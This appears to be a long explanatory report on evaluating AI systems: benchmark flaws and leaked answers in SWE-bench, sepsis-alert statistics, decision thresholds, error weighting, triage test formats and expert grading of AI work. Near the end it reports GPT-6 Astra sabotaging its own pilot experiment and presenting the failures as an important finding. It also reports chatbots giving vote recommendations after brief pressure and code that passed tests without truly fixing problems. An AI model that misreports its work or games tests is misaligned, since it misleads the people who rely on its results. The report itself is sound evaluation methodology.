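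In *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) cite a case where a model's results in deployment differed from its test results by 61 percentage points. They attribute such gaps to unstated assumptions of two kinds. Task assumptions are about the work itself, for example that a patient will ask one clear question rather than ramble over several messages. A better test can relax these. Outcome assumptions are about what the score represents, for example that a correct diagnosis leads to a healthier patient. No benchmark can check these, however realistic its questions are.

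General benchmarks can also rank systems in the wrong order for a particular job. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians graded AI tools' answers to questions that doctors had asked at work. The paper suggests that general-purpose models do well on general tests but less well on tests that target a specific setting, where specialized tools can beat them by a wide margin. It adds that the specialized tools may not do well in other settings.

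Biologists have had the same problem. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) describes a model that learned to identify animals from more than three million camera-trap photographs, taken in 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate on photographs from those studies but as little as 36% accurate on other collections from the same region. In another example, the models that scored best on standard measures of tracking the posture of birds in flocks were not the most accurate when researchers checked their results by hand.

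They conclude that most or all current measures of how well models transfer are severely misleading outside tightly constrained uses. Their cases don't fully support this, since 36% was the worst result for that model, and Miller and colleagues found that accuracy at familiar camera locations predicted accuracy at new ones fairly well for some models. But a correct ranking of models is not enough if the best one is right only a third of the time. Their advice that users test a model on their own labelled data before relying on it is hard to dispute.

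### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Models kept their rankings when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set, partly because developers had trained them on a fixed set of images that excluded the test images. Language models learn from large parts of the public internet, which may include a test's questions and answers.

OpenAI found leaked answers and faulty grading in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks it released in 2024 after three engineers had reviewed each one. Each task is a real problem from an open-source project. The model reads the description and writes a fix, and hidden tests then check the fix. Over the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's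 models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts.

A review of hard tasks from the benchmark found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The most common flaw was a test that required details the task description never mentioned. In one case, the hidden tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks could score at most 83.6%, so the best models may already have been close to that limit.

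Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31. In one of those tasks, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a recollection of when the project's developers had added it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's ID number.

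Leaked test answers raise scores and over-strict tests lower them, so no one can correct a published score by subtracting a fixed amount. Leaks can also change how models rank, because one developer's training data may contain more of the answers than another's. Koyejo lists leaks among the things that can make a benchmark useless even as a compass, along with saturation, where the best models all score about the same.

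OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks are also broken. Engineers judged 249 tasks faulty, and a review that relied more on AI agents found 200. Some of the tests would pass an incomplete fix. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people trust. But it was criticizing a test it had helped create and then one it had endorsed, and it published examples that other programmers can check.

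### Questions to ask about a score

An evaluator can learn a good deal about a score before running anything. These questions are a reasonable start:

| Question | Reassuring answer | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Whose cases are they? | Requests from people like the intended users | Exam questions, or records from other sites |
| What is the format? | The same kind of input and output as in use | Multiple choice, where users will type freely |
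| Who or what is the grader? | Experts have checked a sample of its verdicts | Nobody has published any check |
| How old is the test? | The tasks are private, or newer than the model's training data | The answers have been online for years |
| Which version took it? | The same model, scaffold and settings that are for sale | An earlier model, or a special research set-up |
| How big is the lead? | Larger than the margin of error | A point or two on a few hundred tasks |

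Shortlisting needs the least evidence, because a mistake only leads to some extra testing. Ranking near the top on two or three sound tests of related work is enough to include a chatbot, even if the test cases come from elsewhere. The list should have several candidates. The model that came first on the new ImageNet test was in the top four on the old one, but not first. On a 500-question test with scores around 80%, two chatbots less than about five points apart are effectively tied, unless the results for each question show a consistent difference.

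A benchmark score is grounds for rejecting a system when the test is sound, its tasks are no harder than the real work, and the score is still far below what users need. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gets one in five plainly worded questions about adult doses wrong. It is unlikely to do better with customers who misspell the medicine and forget to mention their age, so the pharmacy can drop it. The evaluator should first check whether an overly strict test marked good answers wrong.

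All other systems need further testing, including any whose excellent score comes from a different version, an old public test or a grader that nobody has checked. The pharmacy could take 300 past enquiries that have never been online, have a pharmacist write down what a good answer to each must contain, and test each shortlisted chatbot on them. If a chatbot gets about 90% right, the margin of error is between three and four percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a drop as large as the camera-trap model's, but far too imprecise to show that seriously dangerous answers occur less than once in 1,000 conversations.

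## Turning error rates into consequences

To estimate how much harm a system's errors will do, an evaluator needs to know how often each kind of error will occur in use and how harmful each kind is. The calculation is simple for a medical alert, which can fail in only two ways. It can miss a sick patient or send staff to someone who doesn't have the condition.

### An alert with 80% accuracy

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment improves survival, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. The program updates each patient's score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a level the hospital has set.

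Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the program. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the program on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They found an AUROC of 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

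Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US federal agencies and gave the program no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. Timing matters because an order for a test or drug is a clue that a doctor already suspects something. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later study in which the program did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before any treatment or test.

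Michigan's hospital had set its alert level within the range that Epic suggested, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Rounded to 1,000 admissions, the results look like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 157 | 180 |
| No alert | 47 | 773 | 820 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

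The alert caught 23 of the 70 sepsis cases, a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 33%. It correctly raised no alert for 773 of the 930 patients without sepsis, a specificity of 83%. Of its 180 alerts, 23 were right, a positive predictive value (the medical term for precision) of about 13%. The study's unrounded counts give 12%, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

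The alert was right about 796 patients in 1,000, an accuracy of about 80%. A program that never raised an alert would be right about all 930 patients without sepsis and score 93%, while missing every case. Wherever the target is rare, a program that never flags it will have high accuracy.

Many of the 23 correct alerts gave staff no new information, because doctors had already spotted those patients. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis in the study, the alert identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time, or one such patient for every 38 alerts.

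### How common the condition is

The base rate is how common the condition is among the patients the system sees. Sensitivity describes only people who have the condition and specificity only people who don't, but the positive predictive value mixes the two groups, so it depends on the base rate $p$:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)}$$

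If the Michigan alert kept its sensitivity and specificity, about 4% of its alerts would be right in a hospital where 2% of patients develop sepsis, and about a third would be right in one where 20% do.

Epic released a revised model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The revised model outperformed the original at every site. To compare the sites fairly, they found the score threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

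| Site | AUROC | Sepsis rate | Score needed to catch 60% | Specificity | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

At MetroHealth, in Cleveland, the model ranked patients best and raised the fewest false alarms among patients without sepsis. But a smaller share of its alerts were correct there than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. At all four sites, a program that never raised an alert would have had higher accuracy than the model.

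The scores in the fourth column show why copying an alert level from another hospital is risky. Michigan's alert would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Emory's level of 37, and Emory's staff would have received more false alarms at Michigan's level of 14.

Putting a new base rate into the formula doesn't always fix the problem, because sensitivity and specificity can change as well. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied the revised model to 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, using an alert level of 25, Epic's recommended starting point. Sepsis occurred in 0.7% of stays by patients under 34 and 7% of stays by patients over 69. Applying the formula to the older group with the sensitivity and specificity measured in the younger group would have given a prediction that 77% of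 alerts would be right, but only 14% were. Nearly a third of the older patients without sepsis set off an alert, compared with fewer than 1% of the younger ones, probably because older patients have more of the abnormal readings that the model picks up.

The base rate also depends on who counts as having the condition. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run of the revised model on 198,494 hospital visits in and around Boston, judged by three official definitions of sepsis. The sepsis rate was 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2%, depending on the definition, and the share of alerts that were correct ranged from 5.9% to 11.4% at the reported cut-offs. The model's AUROC was highest, at 0.94, under the definition with the lowest sepsis rate, but its alerts were more often correct under the definition with the highest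 rate.

The ratio of false to true alerts also depends on what is counted. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once, and 24 when they checked each prediction against the following eight hours. The second figure is closer to what a nurse sees during a shift. Wong and colleagues suggest temporarily silencing repeat alerts, but in the Boston data an eight-hour silence cut the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm could block a correct one later.

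### Choosing when to act

A decision threshold is the predicted risk at or above which someone acts, for instance by examining the patient or starting treatment. Choosing a threshold by risk only works if the predicted risks are right. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 have the condition. The revised Epic model gives scores from 0 to 100 that look like percentages, but Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

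A good AUROC doesn't guarantee good calibration. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the extreme example of dividing all of a model's predicted risks by 100. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but even a woman who almost certainly has cancer gets a predicted risk below any sensible threshold.

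Van Calster and colleagues use the real example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, so that surgeons can choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In a test on 894 women, there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. When the researchers adjusted the predicted risks to match the observed outcomes, more cancers crossed the 10% threshold, but so did more benign tumours, and the model's accuracy fell even though its risk estimates had improved.

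The right threshold depends on what the errors cost. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it in one step. Let $G$ be the gain from treating someone who has the condition, and $L$ the loss from treating someone who doesn't. Treating a patient whose risk is $r$ is worthwhile if $rG > (1-r)L$. The two sides are equal at the threshold

$$t = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

A surgeon who would accept nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that removes a cancer values the benefit of removing the cancer at nine times the harm of an unnecessary operation, so $t$ is 10%. Van Calster and colleagues object to the common practice of choosing the threshold that maximizes sensitivity plus specificity. That method treats the two as equally important, which is almost never true in medicine.

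### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used this relationship to score a model by its consequences. Their measure, net benefit, credits the model with the cases it finds and subtracts a penalty for its false alarms. For a group of $n$ patients it is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

At a threshold of 10%, the harm of a false alarm counts as one ninth of the benefit of finding a case. The 157 false alarms per 1,000 Michigan admissions therefore cancel out about 17 of the 23 cases found. The net benefit is 0.006, equivalent to finding six cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. The natural comparisons are doing nothing, which always has a net benefit of zero, and responding to every patient as if the system had raised an alert.

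| Policy | Net benefit if staff act at 10% risk | Net benefit if staff act at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the alert | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| Respond to every patient | −0.033 | 0.021 |
| Respond to nobody | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10%, the alert is the best of the three policies, though not by much. At 5%, it is better to respond to everyone and ignore the alert. Staff who would act at 5% think it worth examining 19 patients without sepsis to find one with it. Of the 820 patients without an alert, 47 had sepsis, a risk of 5.7%, so by that standard staff should also examine these patients, whom they would skip if they followed the alert.

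Following the alert is therefore the best policy only if the threshold lies between 5.7%, the risk among patients without an alert, and about 13%, the risk among patients with one. Below that range, staff should see everyone, and above it, an alert doesn't justify acting. With the study's unrounded counts, the range is slightly lower, at 5.4% to 12.1%.

This calculation counts every case the alert caught as a true positive, including patients whose doctors had already acted in time. If those alerts were worthless and only the 183 overlooked patients counted, the net benefit would be negative at both thresholds. The calculation also assumes that responding to an alert helps the patient, which only a trial of patient outcomes can show.

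The formula also shows why accuracy is a poor guide here. At a threshold of 50%, $t/(1-t)$ is 1, so one false alarm cancels out one case found. For any fixed group of patients, ranking systems by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by net benefit at that threshold. Choosing an alert by accuracy therefore means deciding that staff should examine a patient only when sepsis is more likely than not.

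ADNEX had almost the same accuracy as the sepsis alert, but its errors had very different consequences:

| | Sepsis alert, Michigan | ADNEX, 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with the condition | 7% | 49% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a program that flags nobody | 93% | 51% |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 95% |
| Specificity | 83% | 64% |
| Share of flagged patients with the condition | 13% | 72% |
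| Net benefit at 10% | 0.006 | 0.44 |
| Net benefit of treating everyone | −0.033 | 0.43 |

The net benefits of the two tools aren't directly comparable, because a tool's net benefit can't exceed the share of its patients who have the condition. Each tool should be compared with the alternatives for its own patients. ADNEX's seemingly small lead over giving everyone advanced surgery equals about 13 fewer unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women, after allowing for the 20 cancers the model missed.

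### When people disagree about the costs

There is often no single correct threshold. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio of loss to gain as subjective and likely to vary between clinicians and between patients. When Van Calster and colleagues consulted clinicians from different countries about ovarian surgery, reasonable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon using the 5% threshold accepts 19 unnecessary operations to treat one cancer, compared with 1.5 at 40%.

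Vickers and Elkin proposed calculating net benefit across the whole range of thresholds and plotting it as a "decision curve". If one system is best throughout, people don't need to agree on a threshold. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both alternatives at every threshold from 5% to 40%. Dutta and colleagues found that the revised sepsis model was useful only at low thresholds, where false alarms matter little.

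If the best choice changes within the range, the evaluator has to find out whose threshold applies. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the Michigan study, arguing that a higher alert level would suit attending physicians and nurses. That is reasonable, since a specialist team doing quick checks can handle more false alarms than a doctor who has to interrupt other work. But a higher level would also have lowered the alert's sensitivity, which was already only 33%, and a better choice of level would not have improved the AUROC of 0.63. TechTarget reported that a Northwell Health review found a similar average AUROC of 0.65 across outside tests of the sepsis model.

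The threshold also depends on the action. A nurse's visit takes a few minutes, so a risk of 5% might justify it. Starting strong antibiotics can harm a patient who doesn't need them, so it would probably require a higher risk. A hospital that copies its threshold from a study should check that the study used it for the same action.

### Weighing errors in written outputs

Chatbot answers, transcripts and summaries can go wrong in many ways, so evaluators need more than one exchange rate between errors. They can give each level of severity $s$ a weight $w_s$, count the failures $n_s$ at that level in $N$ outputs, and calculate

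$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_s w_s\, n_s$$

Suppose a pharmacy tests two chatbots on 1,000 conversations each. Chatbot A makes 40 minor mistakes, such as giving the wrong opening hours. Chatbot B makes 10 minor mistakes and one dangerous mistake that could seriously injure someone. If a dangerous mistake counts as much as 10 minor ones, B has not only fewer errors but also a lower weighted error per conversation, 0.02 against 0.04. If it counts as much as 100, A has the lower weighted error, 0.04 against 0.11. The order changes at a weight of 30, so the pharmacy only needs to decide whether a dangerous mistake is more than 30 times as bad as giving the wrong opening hours, which is easy to answer.

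Weighting errors is well established in some fields. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026), a paper on programs that read printed text, describes a method for judging translations in which annotators mark each error, classify it and weight it by severity. It also lists several similar measures for speech recognition.

The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a program substitutes, drops or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. It counts every word the same. In a set of recorded medical conversations that *MedWER* (2026) examines, only 2.7% of the words are medical terms. A program could substitute the wrong word for every one of them and add less than three percentage points to its error rate.

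*Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how such errors affect the notes that AI tools write for doctors. The researchers took recordings of 272 practice consultations with actors as patients, added background noise, and ran the noisy and clean versions through the same speech recognizer and language model. Another AI model graded the resulting notes against a list of facts that physicians had checked. Steady noise, such as office or traffic sounds, raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes.

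Their examples show how a single wrong or missing word can change the meaning of what a patient said. Two hours of intense pain became two days, which makes an emergency look less urgent. A patient who could climb three or four flights of stairs before getting breathless was recorded as managing three or four steps. Another patient denied having a circular rash, but the recognizer dropped the negation, so the transcript recorded one.

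Agreeing on the weights is harder than applying them. In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians rated 298 faulty transcriptions of patients' speech by whether the errors would change their understanding of the patient's condition. The word error rate tracked these ratings poorly. But the clinicians gave the same rating only 79% of the time, and most of their disagreements were over whether an error had no effect or a minimal one. These disagreements matter little if both levels have small weights. An evaluator can test this by recalculating the weighted error with each rater's scores separately and checking whether the systems' ranking changes.

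An average severity also doesn't show which kinds of error are dangerous. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 emergency visits, found invented and missing information in AI summaries, but the individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* sorted the errors in AI-drafted discharge summaries at a hospital in Japan by type. Of 19 statements that the patient's records did not support, 10 were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. These included five of the six fabrications and five of the 12 errors of context. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer with limited time should look for fabrications first.

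A large weight also magnifies the effect of chance. Chatbot B gave one dangerous answer in 1,000 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 180. If that answer counts as 100 minor errors, it accounts for most of B's score, yet a second test of the same size could easily contain no dangerous answers or three. The pharmacy should therefore report the rate of dangerous answers separately, with its margin of error, and compare it with the rate the pharmacy decided to tolerate for errors of that severity.

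## Choosing the question format and the grader

The pharmacy can weigh its chatbot's errors only if it counts them correctly. It still has to decide how to put its 300 past enquiries to the chatbot and who will mark the replies. A poor choice of either can make the chatbot seem safer or more dangerous than it is.

### A triage exam for a chatbot

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for health questions, and within weeks OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using it. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently someone needs care, and published the results in *Nature Medicine*. Mount Sinai, their institution, describes the design in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The team wrote 60 cases from 21 medical specialties, and three physicians independently judged the urgency of each using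 the guidelines of 56 medical societies. The team then gave the chatbot 16 versions of each case, changing details such as the patient's race or access to insurance, for a total of 960 interactions.

The chatbot rated more than half of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. It did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in one asthma case it advised waiting even though its explanation mentioned early signs of respiratory failure. It also rated 65% of non-urgent cases as too urgent, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a commentary from the American Academy of Family Physicians.

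Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the 51.6% figure for missed emergencies reflects the exam as much as the chatbot. The prompts told the chatbot to choose one of four letters, each standing for a level of urgency. It had to use only the information in the message and choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. People who type their symptoms into a phone rarely set such rules.

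ChatGPT Health was unavailable in the critics' region, so they tested five general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One of the researchers directed two AI models to write 17 cases and reviewed the cases for accuracy. The five models then answered patient-style messages about these cases 850 times with the exam rules and 850 times without them. They also answered a tidier clinical version under the exam rules.

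| Wording of the case | Exam rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Organized clinical summary | Yes | 68.0% |
| Patient-style message | Yes | 63.6% |
| Patient-style message | No | 70.1% |

Dropping the exam rules raised accuracy by about six points, more than chance would easily explain. But the clinical summary with exam rules scored only two points below the patient-style message without them, so the effects of the two exam-like features partly cancelled out. The comparison is also imperfect because the clinical version came with different background instructions and the grader changed with the format. Letter answers needed no interpretation, but for free-text replies, two AI models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had to decide what level of urgency each reply recommended. Both were also among the five models tested.

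The clearest result concerns a single asthma emergency, which the researchers put to each model 25 times in each format:

| Model | Correct when it had to pick a letter | Correct in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

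Three of the models always recommended emergency care when they answered in their own words, but usually chose a less urgent option when they had to pick a letter. The other exam rules had no comparable effect when added one at a time. This is strong evidence that a forced choice can create a failure, but it gives little indication of how often that happens, because the 25 runs all used the same case.

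Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran the original team's wording of two emergencies, the asthma case and a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The results went the other way. The five models recommended emergency care in six of ten runs with the full exam wording. They clearly did so in only four of 20 runs when the researchers removed the rules and kept the patient's question, and in one of 20 with only the patient's account. The runs are few, but they make the critique's title look too strong. Its more careful statement, that the 51.6% depends heavily on the format and is not a stable estimate of what the product does in use, is better supported.

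Neither side can tell from single messages composed by researchers whether the true rate is higher or lower. Ramaswamy's team argued that written cases are a lenient test because real patients leave symptoms out. The critics reply that patients also describe symptoms misleadingly, but that a chatbot in ordinary use can ask about them. In an Oxford trial, chatbots did much worse when members of the public held the conversations themselves.

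Exam formats can also inflate scores. If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly among $m$ options on the rest, its expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

A model that knows 60% of the answers to a four-option test will score about 70%, because it will guess about a quarter of the rest correctly. The options probably raise its score further, since they can remind it of an answer it would not have produced unaided. A pharmacy's customers will ask questions without listing possible answers, so the model will not have this help.

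Fixed choices make answers easier to mark, and an evaluator who wants to keep them can check whether they distort the results. The pharmacy could give the chatbot 50 of its enquiries in both formats and have the pharmacist read every pair where the verdicts differ. If the free-text replies are usually better, the fixed-choice test understates the quality of the replies customers would get.

### Testing the version that people use

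How testers access a system can matter as much as how they word the questions. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) put voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) gives the October results. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could lead a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about voting one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case that reporters saw, Claude told a Michigan voter that the registration deadlines were later than they really were.

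Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that IFPG had run part of the test through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model, so some of Claude's key safeguards may have been inactive. IFPG replied that a separate internal study had found Claude's answers through the API and the website comparable.

The objection is reasonable in principle, because a finished product may include instructions, searches and filters that the bare model lacks. IFPG's comparison is the right way to answer it, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of questions. With 100 questions through each channel, an error rate of one in three has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine percentage points, so a real difference of ten points could easily go unnoticed.

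This dispute also arose in early 2024, when election officials and AI researchers tested five models on voting questions, also through APIs, and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) noted that people do not query chatbots in quite that way.

For agents, the surrounding software can change which model performs better. ShellBench tests models on everyday tasks, such as handling email and bills, in several software environments. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment called Pi but worse in Anthropic's Claude Code. A buyer who read only one of those rankings could pick the wrong model for the other environment.

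The best channel for a test is the one that users will have. Voters use a website or an app, so testers should too, even though it is slower. If the pharmacy builds its own chatbot on a model's API, the API is the right channel, provided the test includes the pharmacy's instructions, leaflet library and filters.

The test also needs conversations as long as the real ones. NPR's journalists posed as voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. The journalists then wrote that they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list, and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini gave one. A test that ended with the first reply would have recorded five proper refusals and missed the four failures, unlike the asthma test, whose artificial format may have created failures.

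Voting tests also differ in what they count as a failure. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found that 29% of answers to its general English questions were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. That is about twice IFPG's 13.9% for wrong or outdated answers, but more than half of the answers ISD counted were merely incomplete or unclear. The share that could seriously mislead a voter was 12%, which is close to IFPG's figure, though the groups asked different questions and the match may be a coincidence.

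### Code that passes its tests and fails review

Programming tasks allow the cheapest kind of grading, in which a program runs tests on the finished code. In March 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared such tests with the judgement of maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into an open-source project. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI audited.

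Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. As in their normal work, the maintainers could accept a change or send it back, and they had to give a reason if they sent it back. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change, although they may sometimes have guessed, because AI-written code has recognizable patterns and a maintainer might remember a human fix that the project had already adopted. Each round of reviews included at most one attempt at any task, and the maintainers became neither stricter nor more lenient as they saw the same task again.

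Reviewers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR measured this by mixing in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, but rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably over finishing touches.

The study then divided each score by the score of the human-written changes. Maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, so if they accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The human-written changes all passed the automated tests, so the test scores need no adjustment. On average, the maintainers' adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. These two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers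 on about 23%, or roughly a third after the adjustment.

The gap ranged from 18 points in one project to 43 in another. Each project had only one or two maintainers, so some of that variation may reflect individual taste. The averages are also calculated on the assumption that a maintainer would reject any change that fails the tests. A small check supported this, since the tests had rejected a valid change in only one of 27 tasks. But with a sample that small, the true rate could be nearly one in five, and OpenAI's audit found many tests that were too strict.

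Maintainers sent back changes mainly because the code didn't fix the problem, broke other parts of the software, or worked but was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed without properly solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 satisfied maintainers hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but more of its failures were due to code quality alone.

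A maintainer who must read and repair the code for years has good reason to send back poor code, but someone who needs a script for one afternoon may not care. An evaluator who used the maintainers' verdicts to judge how well the system serves the script user would underestimate it, just as the automated tests overestimated it for the maintainers.

The maintainers' scores also rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the evidence for this is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points. When the analysis includes only models that led the field on release, the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

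METR's result undermines the idea that a score of 60% means a model can resolve 60% of real software problems unaided. But METR notes that the study does not compare models and people on equal terms, because the models had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after feedback. It also accepts that better instructions might remove many of the faults, and that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models. The newest model in the study came out in 2025, so the gap may be different for the models now on sale.

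### Experts grading whole pieces of work

Automated tests at least exist for code, but nobody can write one for most office work, so someone has to judge the result. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used rubrics, which list the requirements a good piece of work has to meet, and held the models to the standard they expect of employees.

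*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each met 65% of the requirements on average. They also scored nearly the same, 166 and 164, on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

A month later, the index and the hand grades no longer agreed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two successors, which again roughly tied on the index. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. If the November test was about as small as October's, two or three tasks with lopsided scores could account for a good part of the 17-point gap. Even so, the hand grades would be more useful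 than the index for choosing a model for this kind of work.

Hong and colleagues give some reasons why an index might miss such differences. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models toward them. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The experiment would have passed a checklist that covered only whether it had run and whether the write-up contained findings.

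A rubric score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the outputs are ready to use. Every output with that score would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it. Even a very high average can hide unfinished work. If a rubric has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 36% of its outputs meet all 20. Real requirements are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but a user who needs finished work should ask for the share of outputs that meet every essential requirement.

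Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. That makes sense for tracking progress on unsolved work, but it means that "none met the standard on any task" describes only the tasks that remained. A test meant to estimate how much of a job a model can do should keep the easy tasks.

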